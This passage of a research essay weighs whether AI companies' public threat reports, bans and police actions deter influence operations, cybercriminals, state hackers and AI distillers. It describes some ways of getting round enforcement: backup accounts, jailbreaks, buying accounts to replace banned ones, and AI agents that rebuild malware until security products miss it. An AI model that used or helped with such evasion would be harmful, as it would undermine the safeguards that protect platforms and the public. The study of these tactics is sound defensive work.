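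In the decision rule, R (the loss from exposure) was probably positive for Bogus Bylines but may at times have been negative (a gain) for the SDA. Both seem to have been propaganda contractors, so the difference comes from what they sold. Exposure damages a product that works only while readers trust a byline, but it can promote one that the client judges by how much it upsets foreigners. The contractor's internal reports might show whether the client saw it that way, but the accounts of OpenAI's findings do not describe the reports' contents.

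### Data Center Bandwagon's plans for enforcement

The Chinese social media team that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 had planned for enforcement. OpenAI called the team's campaign Data Center Bandwagon because its members posed as Americans on X and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The team also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of them, Li Ying, known online as "Teacher Li".

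The team used ChatGPT to write and edit work reports which, like the status reports on the Takaichi campaign, described the operators' methods. OpenAI found that the operators' objectives included keeping accounts alive for a long time by "anticipating platform enforcement". One report, a study of Facebook, recommended building trustworthy personas with posts about daily life, combining ordinary posts with paid advertisements, and testing topics and formats on different audiences. The team had also examined Facebook's reporting mechanisms. It planned to create backup accounts and keep accounts' activity separate so that the platform would not notice the accounts were coordinated.

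These precautions are a clear case of restrictive deterrence, in which offenders hide better instead of stopping. The team treated losing accounts as a predictable part of doing business. Backup accounts make a ban less disruptive, but they don't reduce the harm from a report that describes the whole operation, and OpenAI's summary of the documents mentions no plan for that. Perhaps the team did not expect such a report, or did not think its provincial clients would care.

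The planning was better than the results, since hardly anyone engaged with the posts. The plans also concerned social media platforms, so they are only indirect evidence of how the team viewed AI companies. The team used ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and uploaded a document about evading detection to a company that looks for such operations. A team that seriously feared exposure by OpenAI would probably have edited that document elsewhere.

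### Perception hacking

An operation can gain influence by making people think it already has influence. This tactic, known as perception hacking, works even if nobody believes, or even sees, the operation's posts. If voters suspect that foreign trolls are behind every opinion they dislike, they may stop trusting one another or the result of an election. An exaggerated threat report can spread this suspicion for the operators, and reach many more people than their own accounts.

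Exposing Data Center Bandwagon risked discrediting genuine complaints about data centres. Many Americans object to data centres for their own reasons, and OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing concerns about energy prices. A reader who remembered only that China was behind some of the complaints might dismiss a neighbour's as propaganda. OpenAI also has an interest in the subject, since it needs data centres to run its models. It reduced that risk by stating that it had found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026) put this finding in its headline, telling readers that the campaign had "achieved basically nothing".

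An operation's impact is harder to report when the operation has had some effect. OpenAI could not honestly have described Dark Clark as a failure, and leaving out the Peruvian case would have deprived schools and editors of a useful warning. Perception hacking is a reason to describe the impact in such cases exactly. "One school held an event, and one politician reacted" gives a contractor less to boast about than "Category 5", even though both describe the same operation.

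### Reactions to AI companies' reports

The SDA's video and the messages from the second leak show people reacting to a government's accusation, a news article and debunks. None of the passages described here mentions an AI company's threat report, though others may. OpenAI reported on Doppelganger in May 2024, four months before journalists began publishing the SDA's files, and the SDA, which monitored more than 1,000 opinion leaders, could easily have found the report.

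OpenAI's account of Doppelganger would have been a poor advertisement for the campaign. It described, for example, a group of accounts that turned articles from one of the campaign's German websites into short posts for a Facebook page, and it noted that OpenAI's models had refused to draw cartoons of European politicians. The report did not end the wider effort. Recorded Future (2024) found in November that Operation Undercut, a related SDA operation that OpenAI had partly documented in May, used AI to enhance its videos.

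The International Burke Institute's statement after its exposure in August 2026 is the nearest thing to a direct response, but it was written for the public, and its writers may have told whoever was paying them something quite different. The statement disputed Le Monde's coverage of OpenAI's findings. As quoted by Fortune, it argued that other people's use of the institute's name or publications was not in itself evidence of "cooperation, coordination, funding" or similar ties. Brandt notes that nobody signed it. The statement defended the institute's reputation as a genuine think tank, which suggests its writers saw exposure as a threat to that reputation.

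## What warnings, takedowns and publicity have done to cybercriminals

Internal documents show how propagandists talk about exposure, but not how much activity it prevents. The best measurements of that effect come from policing, where researchers have counted attacks after police warned hackers, seized their websites and mocked them in public.

### Warnings to intruders

Maimon and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, built computers solely for hackers to break into. Some showed intruders a warning banner once they were inside, and the rest showed no banner. The researchers recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in one experiment and 3,768 on 502 computers in another. The banner shortened intruders' visits, an example of restrictive deterrence, but did not make them leave at once or break in less often. On repeat visits,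 the effect was weaker if the computer had a fast connection, perhaps because intruders would risk more for such a machine.

In a later experiment by Maimon and co-authors, a banner had no significant effect on whether intruders explored the system or changed its file permissions, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. That gives little sign that shorter visits limit the damage intruders do. Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, tested in a randomized trial whether a message about surveillance affected the commands intruders typed. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, list this trial among three studies in which banners did not reduce the number of intrusions.

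Critics of these experiments point out that the researchers could not tell people from bots, which don't read warnings. If half the intrusions were automated and lasted as long as the others, a banner that shortened human intrusions by 40% would appear to shorten intrusions by only 20% overall. The experiments may therefore understate the effect on people. In another experiment that Moneva and Leukfeldt cite, some warnings halved the number of visits to a barely legal pornography website. Those visitors were probably less committed than someone who has already broken into a computer.

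### Attacks for hire

Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. A month's use typically costs $10 to $20. Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of a video game, and for years many of them believed this was legal.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured how police action affected this market. They counted attacks around the world by running decoy servers that booters unknowingly used. They modelled the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for steady growth and school holidays, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level. Five such periods matched known events.

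| Event | Attacks compared with the expected level | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section (October 2016) | 30% lower | 13 weeks |
| A court sentenced a man over vDOS, a large booter (December 2017) | 24% lower | 3 weeks |
| Police seized Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% lower | 3 weeks, after a two-week delay |
| A court sentenced an author of Mirai, a tool for large attacks (October 2018) | 40% lower | 8 weeks |
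| The FBI seized 15 booter domains and arrested three operators (December 2018) | 32% lower | 10 weeks |

This method involves finding a fall in attacks and then looking for its likely cause, so the fall can be attributed to the wrong event. The 13 weeks after HackForums closed its booter section include an international operation in December 2016 in which police arrested 34 people and cautioned 101. The FBI's seizures came at the end of the eight weeks after the Mirai sentence, when attacks were already far below trend.

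There is also good evidence that the police caused some of these falls. Attacks reported by the booters dropped at the same times as those recorded by the decoy servers. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but rose by 146% in the Netherlands for four weeks. Dutch police had led the operation, and the researchers think the attackers were taking revenge.

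The longest effects came from making booters harder to find. Attacks stayed down for 13 weeks after HackForums closed the section where customers compared services and swapped advice, although nobody had seized a booter. The FBI's operation shut two of the three largest booters. Some customers moved to the third, which ended up with about 60% of the market, and the market eventually recovered.

News of the court cases is the closest equivalent here to a threat report, because it publicised the consequences of an offence without shutting anything down. Collier and colleagues concluded that it had no consistent effect. Attacks on British and French targets fell after the vDOS sentence, but attacks on American and German targets did not change significantly. After a court sentenced the operator of another booter to two years in April 2017, their model showed no fall in attacks.

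### Reaching people who are searching for an attack

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that booter attacks were illegal. Only people in the UK saw them. During 2017, attacks had been rising on both British targets (a slope of 3.2 on a common index) and American ones (5.3). During the campaign, the British slope fell to −0.1 while the American slope rose to 6.8. British attacks started growing again a few months after the adverts stopped.

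The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. In January 2018 Google showed the adverts about 12,700 times, and people clicked on them 517 times. Collier and colleagues think the campaign mainly discouraged newcomers. They think the adverts worked by contradicting a common belief among booter users that the attacks were harmless and more or less legal, which they do not regard as classical deterrence.

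Later campaigns were less successful. Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven that police ran in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. They used records of about two million attacks to compare those countries with six similar European countries that had no campaign. The effects were mixed, and they judged the campaigns "not clearly effective" in the short term. Dutch police had found that adverts about spoiling things for friends drew the most engagement, but people can click on an advert without changing their minds.

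The adverts' effect may be hard to detect partly because attacks on one country often come from another. In one booter's records, only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If adverts had persuaded a tenth of Dutch attackers to stop, attacks on Dutch targets would have fallen by about 5%, which would be easy to miss in such noisy figures. The British study had the same weakness, so its striking result may have been partly luck.

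### A takedown in two waves

On 14 December 2022, police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. They seized another 13 domains in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the results. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor booters beforehand, which makes their rather disappointing findings more credible.

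Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Their operators bought similar domain names, announced them on Telegram and gave customers a few free days as compensation. Of the 23 operators whose booters did not return, two openly gave up and tried to sell their code or find freelance work. These disappearances are much better evidence of quitting than AI companies have, because a booter needs a public website and researchers can see whether it is still there. However, an operator could have started a new booter under another name.

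The sites that returned had 80–90% fewer visits than before, but customers had alternatives. About a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves.

Vu and colleagues found that the first wave cut attacks by 20–40% for at most about six weeks. In data from the decoy servers used in the 2019 study, their model estimated that attacks fell 39% below the expected level (a coefficient of −0.499), with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 62%. Some of the fall may have been seasonal, because attacks tend to fall around Christmas. In two of the four datasets, the same model found a drop of similar size at Christmas 2021, when police had seized nothing. It found no significant drop that year in the other two, so the takedown probably had some effect, but perhaps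 a smaller one than 20–40%.

The second wave had no significant effect on attacks, and all 11 booters returned. Operators seem to have learned from the first wave. The median time between registering a new domain and getting back online fell from 8 hours to 2. The share of seized domains registered in the United States, where the FBI could most easily reach them, fell from 88% to 69%.

### Making criminals distrust one another

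Before the first wave, the National Crime Agency set up fake booters. Anyone who registered saw a police warning, and police visited a few of them. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes the larger aim as "undermining trust in the market". Customers who suspect that the next booter belongs to the police may not try it.

The fake sites had about 7,000 visits in two months and were mostly inactive after a week of heavy traffic. But members of HackForums warned one another about them, so word of them spread beyond the people who visited. Members also seemed more afraid of arrest than in research from five years earlier, when they mostly talked about how incompetent the British police were. The effect of the fake sites can't be separated from that of the seizures and arrests.

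Dark-web drug markets depend on trust even more, since buyers send money to strangers. In November 2014, police closed many of these markets in Operation Onymous. *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) found that the number of active dealers fell for about two months and sales fell by less, with no lasting effect on the trade.

*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* compares Operation Onymous with the 2015 closure of Evolution, then the largest market, whose administrators disappeared with their customers' money. In almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets, the number of sellers fell by 627 after Onymous and by 910 after Evolution closed. Theft by insiders therefore removed more sellers than a large police operation, at least for a while. But the figures count sellers' names rather than people,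 so a seller who reopened under a new name would look like one who had quit.

Publicity may even have helped the drug trade. Collier and colleagues cite research by Isak Ladegaard in which drug markets' revenue appeared to rise after high-profile sentencing. Potential customers may have learned of the markets from news coverage. Police were still closing large markets a decade after Onymous. According to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*, Archetyp had more than half a million active users when a German-led operation shut it down in June 2025.

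*Like aspirin for arthritis* (Décary-Hétu, Faubert and colleagues, 2023) examines what drug-market users wrote on forums about such crackdowns. Some claimed to have quit, while others said they had moved to another site or changed their habits. Vu and colleagues describe the deterrent effect as minor.

Police used humiliation most deliberately against LockBit, a ransomware gang. Such gangs lock victims' files, and often steal them too, then demand payment. LockBit supplied the software and recruited other hackers, called affiliates, to carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. In February 2024, in Operation Cronos, police took over the website where the gang published stolen data and used it to publish information about the gang, copying its countdown clocks. In May they named its leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian.

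Vu and colleagues note that LockBit resurfaced a week after the February operation. To recover, the gang needed more than a new website. It also needed affiliates, who had just learned that the police had been inside its systems. But affiliates who stopped trusting LockBit could continue their attacks with another gang. The police also seized servers and made arrests, so we can't tell from this case what humiliation alone would have achieved.

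### Why a company's report is likely to do less

A threat report usually lacks the features that made these police actions effective. The adverts and banners reached people while they were looking for an attack or carrying one out. A company publishes its report on its website weeks or months after the ban, and the people it describes may never see it. The report rarely carries a threat of arrest and often names no one.

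Even the police measures that closed dozens of services reduced attacks for only weeks. I expect a report that closes nothing new after a ban to affect cybercriminals less, probably too little to measure. This is supported by the mixed results of publicising court cases, even though those cases involved named people and real sentences.

The evidence on search adverts applies better to what AI companies do before they ban a user. A company can see a user's request and reply at once, so it could tell a teenager who asks for help with an attack that the attack is a crime. This would be most useful with novices who don't know the law, since professional extortionists already know it.

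Companies can also disrupt a criminal business without being able to arrest anyone. PayPal closed accounts that booters used to collect payments. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS in which only 11% of customers who had previously paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Most were apparently unwilling to take even a little extra trouble. vDOS probably still made a profit until its operators were arrested.

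An AI company could do the equivalent by making replacement accounts expensive or unreliable, which would raise L (the loss from a ban) in the decision rule.

### What forum members say about AI bans

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study by researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, examines how offenders discuss AI services. The researchers collected 97,895 AI-related threads started on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later added threads up to July 2026.

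Forum members treat AI bans much as they treated social media bans. They buy and sell accounts on the main chatbots and ask for help getting around bans. Some want cheap premium accounts because they keep reaching their usage limits, so not every buyer is replacing a banned account. Since January 2026 they have also talked more about getting around device restrictions with phone farms, racks of phones that make one operator look like many users.

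Safeguards seem to bother them more than bans do. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model doesn't change, but found them slower and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues concluded that guardrails make misuse difficult enough to hold back novices, though determined users can get past them.

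The researchers do not describe any discussion of AI companies' threat reports. They weren't looking for it, so such threads may exist, but their search terms included "Claude" and "OpenAI", so they would probably have noticed if the reports had caused much alarm. However, they studied forums that anyone can join, and professional criminals may discuss the reports in private.

Forum members follow the security press. Much of their talk about voice cloning and faked video, for example, is about news stories. A threat report could reach them the same way, although they might be more interested in a clever new crime than in the ban that followed it.

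The clearest reaction to publicity came from people who claimed to have developed a chatbot marketed to criminals. The product was on the market only briefly. In a message that Hughes and colleagues reworded to protect its writers, the developers complained that the media had damaged their reputation. They protested that their product was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get similar results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. Publicity may have driven them out, but they could also have been looking for an excuse to abandon a product that didn't work very well. Press coverage of such tools had also coincided with many requests for free access, so it may also have attracted customers.

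Distrust may be a bigger obstacle for people trying to replace an account. In 2026 the researchers saw a notable increase in scams on the forums, generally fake offers of access to Claude. Forum users have also noticed that police can monitor them through chatbots. Publishing details of how a company traced someone through their prompts could reinforce that worry, but a careful offender might switch to a private model.

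Prices on these forums could help measure the effect of enforcement. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge to make sexual images that mainstream models refuse to produce, since a higher price may mean that the guardrails work better. Researchers could also track the price of replacement accounts, but they would have to allow for the release of better models, which could raise it too.

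### Scam centres

Most of this research concerns people who choose to commit crimes and could stop. But traffickers lure many scam centre workers with offers of ordinary jobs and hold them by force, so a warning about prison may frighten a worker who cannot act on it. The workers who asked ChatGPT about criminal penalties may have been in this position. Telling such workers how to get help would make more sense than threatening them.

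The managers decide whether the scams continue, and they may never see a message that appears on a worker's screen. For them, losing accounts is an ordinary business expense. In the invented example used earlier, bans cost each scammer $12 a week, while the AI service is worth $500 a week. A centre with 200 workers would therefore gain $100,000 a week from the service and lose $2,400 of it, or 2.4%, to bans. The manager could pay someone to open new accounts full-time and still keep most of the gain.

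Police raids are more like the booter seizures than bans are, because they remove staff and equipment at the same time. A raid can also free people, which makes it worthwhile even if the managers escape and rebuild elsewhere.

Publicity about scams is more likely to work by making potential victims wary than by deterring scammers. Small-time romance scammers on the forums told one another that people had become more suspicious because they were used to seeing automated messages and generated pictures. Scam centres use similar deceptions, so a report that helps people recognise the centres' scripts could reduce their income even if no scammer reads it.

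## What public naming has done to states and companies

Hackers who work for a government seldom have to worry about a police raid. Security companies and governments have been naming them publicly for well over a decade, since before AI companies began publishing threat reports, and governments have sometimes added criminal charges or sanctions. These cases show what exposure can do over several years, including when it comes with penalties that no AI company can impose.

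### The unit that went quiet

On 18 February 2013, the American security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group it called APT1. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled and patient intruder. Mandiant attributed years of theft from companies to the group and identified it as Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The servers the group used to control infected computers became inactive at once, according to Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies*.

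FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) has the best data on what other Chinese hackers did next. FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 successful intrusions from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

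This is the largest fall in state hacking that anyone has linked to public naming. But a lot else happened in those years.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | Mandiant publishes its report; about 60 intrusions are active |
| April 2014 | More than 70 intrusions are active |
| May 2014 | The US charges five PLA officers with stealing trade secrets |
| June 2014 | Canada arrests Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who helped military hackers |
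| Mid-2014 | The fall in intrusions begins |
| April 2015 | President Obama authorises sanctions for serious cyberattacks |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi Jinping agree not to steal intellectual property for commercial gain |
| December 2015 | China reorganises its military cyber forces |
| May 2016 | Fewer than five intrusions are active |

Fourteen months after Mandiant's report came out, APT1's own servers had gone quiet, but the 72 groups together had slightly more active intrusions than before. The report therefore did not start the later fall in intrusions. Nor did the 2015 agreement, since intrusions had by then been falling for more than a year.

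The charges of May 2014 fit the timing better, and according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, some officials in the Obama administration took the fall in Chinese attacks as proof that their approach had worked. But Su Bin, who had told the hackers which files to take about American military aircraft, including the F-35 fighter, was arrested only a month later. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) cites later reporting that Chinese officials took his arrest even more seriously than the charges against the officers. If so, the arrest was the more effective measure, though the public hardly noticed it.

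China also had its own reasons to rein in its hackers. Xi was centralising control of the armed forces and punishing people who used state resources for private ends. Stopping military hackers from stealing for their own profit would have reduced intrusions even without foreign complaints. FireEye credited Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

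The threat of sanctions probably mattered in 2015. Just before Xi visited Washington that September, China arrested several hackers from a list the US government had supplied. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Indictments* calls this "an obvious response" to the threat.

Some of the fall may also come from how intrusions were measured. The 262 intrusions average fewer than seven new ones a month, so a month with 70 active intrusions almost certainly included many that began earlier. If victims learned to expel intruders sooner, the monthly figure would fall even if hackers broke in just as often. FireEye also saw mainly its own customers' networks, and hackers who hid better would have dropped out of its data. A sceptic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* thought the sample was too small to show a rise or a fall.

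The fall was so large that I think it was real, but publicity probably contributed to it indirectly. FireEye argued that Mandiant's report and others like it gave the US government the political support to confront China. An AI company's threat report could help in the same way, but only if a government is willing to act on it.

The improvement lasted about three years. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) cited security executives and government advisers who said China seemed to be keeping its promise. By late 2017, researchers reported that trade-secret theft had increased again. Some of them thought the hacking had moved from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In December 2018, the US charged two of the ministry's officers and accused China of breaking the agreement.

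### Charges against people who will probably never stand trial

Criminal charges are a much stronger form of naming than a threat report. Prosecutors must persuade a grand jury or a judge that they have evidence against particular people, and the charges give police grounds to arrest those people. Hinck and Maurer studied 24 American cases, made public from 2014 onwards, against 93 people whom they linked to China, Iran, Russia, Syria or North Korea. Police had arrested only about six of the 93 (6%). The researchers concluded that the charges did not seem to hurt the governments enough to make them stop.

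The charges affected some individuals more. Russian intelligence officers had used a criminal hacker, Karim Baratov, in their attack on Yahoo. Canada arrested him, and an American court sentenced him to five years in prison. Officers who stay at home face less, but they can no longer travel safely to countries that cooperate with the US, which hinders operations that must be done in person. In April 2018, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, went to the Netherlands to spy on the international chemical weapons watchdog. After the US charged them that October, they could hardly make such a trip again.

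Public accusations can also provoke more hacking. Russian hackers targeted the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which was investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Britain, and the World Anti-Doping Agency, which was investigating Russian athletes. They aimed to discredit both organisations. Hinck and Maurer observe that the pressure led Russia to hack more aggressively.

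*Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (Nguyen, 2022) is the only book-length argument here that criminal charges deter hackers. Nguyen assembled a dataset of "bare" indictments, which charge people whom the US has little chance of putting on trial, and argues that a criminal label spoils the prestige some hackers want and can outweigh the thrill others enjoy, but tends not to deter those who want money. North Korea's Lazarus Group, which steals to raise revenue for the state, carried on after the US charged one of its members. Nguyen acknowledges that nobody has rigorously proven that the charges caused any of the declines that followed them.

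One of Nguyen's cases shows why the effect of public naming is hard to prove. In November 2018, the US charged two Iranians over SamSam, ransomware that had cost hospitals, cities and others more than $30 million. The attacks stopped immediately, and Nguyen classifies the attackers as thrill-seekers. But the US Treasury acted at the same time against two other Iranians connected with the scheme, and published their Bitcoin wallet addresses so that people would refuse to deal with them. The attackers may have stopped because they could no longer easily collect the money. Extortion also looks like a crime committed for profit, so the case supports the theory only if Nguyen's classification is right.

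More recent assessments mostly agree with Hinck and Maurer. *The US Playbook for Digital Warfare* (Friedman, 2026) argues that sanctions and prosecutions burden hackers without necessarily halting their operations. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, 2026) reports that the outside groups that have hacked for Russia or its allies during the war in Ukraine often re-form quickly after appearing to dissolve.

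The effects seem to depend heavily on the country. In September 2025 RUSI, a British defence think tank, brought together officials, researchers and security companies to discuss sanctions on state hackers. Participants said that Russian officers had sometimes won praise at home after the US named them, which would make R (the loss from exposure) negative for them. They said Iranians had suffered more, because sanctions cut them off from Western technology and banks. North Koreans, they reported, kept stealing cryptocurrency but found it much harder to turn into usable money, and sanctions on individual Chinese hackers had little direct effect. These are informed opinions, not measurements, from people who spoke anonymously and some of whom had worked on the policies they were judging.

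### What hacking groups change

Threat reports from security companies are closer to what AI companies publish, because they usually come without charges or sanctions. BAE Systems, a British defence company, reviewed how hacking groups behaved after such reports. Its analyst Saher Naumaan sorted the responses into going quiet, changing methods, retaliating and carrying on as before. Naumaan cautions in *What happens when we unmask the hackers?* that nobody can know why a group did something without asking it.

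APT1 is the best-known group that went quiet. Another is the Iranian group behind Operation Cleaver, which disappeared after a report in late 2014. About a year later a group called OilRig appeared, and BAE's analysts suspected it contained some of the same people. Iranian hacking of aerospace, defence and energy companies resumed at around the same time. If the analysts were right, the report interrupted the group's attacks for several months.

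More often, groups changed their methods. APT10, a Chinese group, had been breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which also gave it access to their clients. After BAE and the accountancy firm PwC exposed this in 2017, the group replaced some of its tools and began to keep its campaigns separate, so that investigators who found one would not find the others. The United States later charged two men over the campaign, which prosecutors said continued into 2018.

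A few groups retaliated against the companies that reported on them. After the security company ClearSky wrote about Charming Kitten, an Iranian group, the group built a copy of ClearSky's website to steal passwords from its staff and customers. Another group responded to a report by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, with a YouTube video on how to disable Kaspersky's software.

FireEye's case notes show that groups from the same country can respond differently. One Chinese group used the same tools against chemical companies for two years. Another had relied on one set of tools since 2009. After a report in late 2014 exposed its favourite tool, it built replacements that were harder to detect, but kept using some of the exposed ones. A third stopped attacking American organisations, which would have looked like deterrence from Washington, but it had shifted its attacks to targets in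 Taiwan, India and Japan.

Naumaan told Dark Reading that groups no longer feel they have to disappear, because governments now accept hacking as an ordinary form of espionage. Replacing tools and servers still takes time and money, though it may be getting easier. The Russian group that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and automatically rebuild it if it was detectable. Publishing a file signature does little to hinder a group that can replace the file without human effort.

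### What everyone else gains

Naming a state hacker can be worthwhile even if the hacker ignores it. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, treat public attribution as a decision with several purposes and significant risks, and argue that more of it is not always better. Egloff, in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, adds that attribution serves different functions in the short, medium and long term. For example, a government can get its allies to join a protest on the day it publishes, but establishing a norm against some kind of attack may take years.

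The effect on allies is the easiest to see. When the US charged the two Chinese officers in December 2018, twelve allied countries publicly condemned China's behaviour. The charges gave them published evidence to cite. Governments have since become more willing to make accusations themselves. In 2025 France for the first time blamed Russian military intelligence for cyberattacks, and Czechia and Singapore attributed operations to Chinese hackers.

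Published evidence can also support sanctions, but a government may decide not to use it. In the December 2018 case, American prosecutors wanted sanctions on several Chinese companies, but the Treasury refused because it feared escalating the trade war. The European Union has had a cyber sanctions system since 2019, but by late 2025 it had listed only 17 people and four organisations, and members of RUSI's group had seen little evidence that the sanctions had frozen significant sums.

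Sanctions put more pressure on the businesses that state hackers depend on than on the hackers themselves. Cryptocurrency exchanges, hosting companies and technology suppliers need banks and foreign customers, and many drop a client once a government has named it. A threat report could also prompt a supplier to drop a client, but the supplier risks a legal penalty only if it ignores sanctions.

Defenders benefit too, partly because one disclosure can lead to another. After several governments published the names of GRU officers in 2018, the investigative group Bellingcat used them to find a vehicle registration list that may have identified 305 of the officers' colleagues. Exposure on that scale would harm an intelligence service much more than a few officers losing their freedom to travel.

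### A secretive campaign and a noisy one

Two large influence operations reacted differently to exposure. Secondary Infektion was a Russian campaign that spread forged documents through accounts it typically used once and then abandoned. It ran for at least six years and attracted very little attention. In May and June 2019, Facebook closed some of the campaign's accounts and researchers described its methods in detail.

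*Lessons Learned and Questions Unanswered*, by the social network analysis company Graphika, reports that the campaign's output dropped steeply in July 2019 and January 2020, and that it produced far less material in English. Graphika thinks repeated exposure "may have triggered" the drops. By April 2020, several research teams had learned to recognise the campaign's habits, so any new story was likely to be exposed quickly.

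The fall could also be an illusion, because Graphika counted only stories that shared a distinctive set of features, such as single-use accounts, forged documents and particular websites. If the campaign's operators dropped those habits after reading about them, Graphika would not have counted their new stories.

The campaign could still do harm with a lower output. In December 2019, Reddit attributed the leak of documents about trade talks between Britain and the US to Secondary Infektion. The documents were genuine, and Graphika treats the leak as evidence that the campaign could have a political impact. Its forgeries had mostly attracted little attention. The operators may therefore have had more impact after their exposure, even if they published less.

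Spamouflage shows no comparable retreat. Researchers have been writing about it since 2019, and the organisation behind the Takaichi campaign, which seems to be connected to Spamouflage, was still starting new operations in October 2025.

The difference may lie in what each operation needed. Secondary Infektion put secrecy ahead of popularity, so exposure destroyed something its operators valued. Spamouflage depends on large numbers of staff and cheap accounts, and its operators count posts in their status reports. Public reports and bans don't make it much harder to produce more posts. However, Secondary Infektion's operators have never been identified, so nobody knows whether they gave up, changed their style or moved to another project.

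### Companies with a name to lose

If the theory is right, publicity should work best on identifiable companies. In November 2017, the US made public charges against three employees of the Chinese company Boyusec for stealing secrets from Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble. A month later the company disbanded. This fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because closing a company is an easy way for its owner or client to escape attention, and its hackers could have found work elsewhere.

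An earlier report may also have mattered. In May 2017, Recorded Future publicly linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security. According to Hinck and Maurer, the hacking described in the charges ended that same month. The report may have scared the hackers into stopping, or the prosecutors may have had no evidence of later hacking. Boyusec itself stayed open for another six months and closed only after the charges.

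The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, did not close after the US charged it and 13 people in February 2018. That October, prosecutors charged the chief accountant of the wider influence programme over activity that had continued into that month. The agency belonged to a Russian company that supported its work, so it had no ordinary customers to scare away.

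Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, announced its closure in May 2018, less than two months after newspapers reported that it had used the data of millions of Facebook users without their permission. The company said the coverage had driven away its customers, but Facebook had also suspended it and British regulators were investigating it. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, stayed in business despite years of damaging reports, even after the US put it on a trade blacklist in 2021. It sells to governments, which may care more about whether spyware works than about the seller's reputation.

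The main question about a named company is therefore who its customers are and whether they mind. This also applies to the Chinese AI developers accused of illicit distillation. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 and again in its September report, which gives the following totals for five companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
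|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, and they cover different periods. DeepSeek's two weeks may have been unusually busy. Still, Anthropic attributes the activity to specific companies with high confidence, and all of it took place after the February disclosure, so being named did not stop DeepSeek or Moonshot. Publicity might have reduced the totals, but newer Claude models also gave the companies more to copy.

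Some of the companies hid their role. MiniMax set up a shell company, with no obvious connection to itself, that resold access to American models and probably collected the conversations. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so it did not need a Claude account. These arrangements conceal a company's involvement, but they also get around Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers, so they don't show that either company feared publicity.

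The accused companies also have a defence that hackers lack, because distillation is a common training method and is not in itself illegal. Anthropic's terms do, however, forbid using Claude's outputs to build a rival. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US that July. Customers who accept that defence have little reason to leave, and may welcome a better model at a lower price.

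In its September report, Anthropic made the more damaging accusation that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Those requests included surveillance footage from a user who probably worked with the Chinese military, and passwords from an engineer at a large state-owned company. DeepSeek forwarded requests that exposed passwords for a Russian government database.

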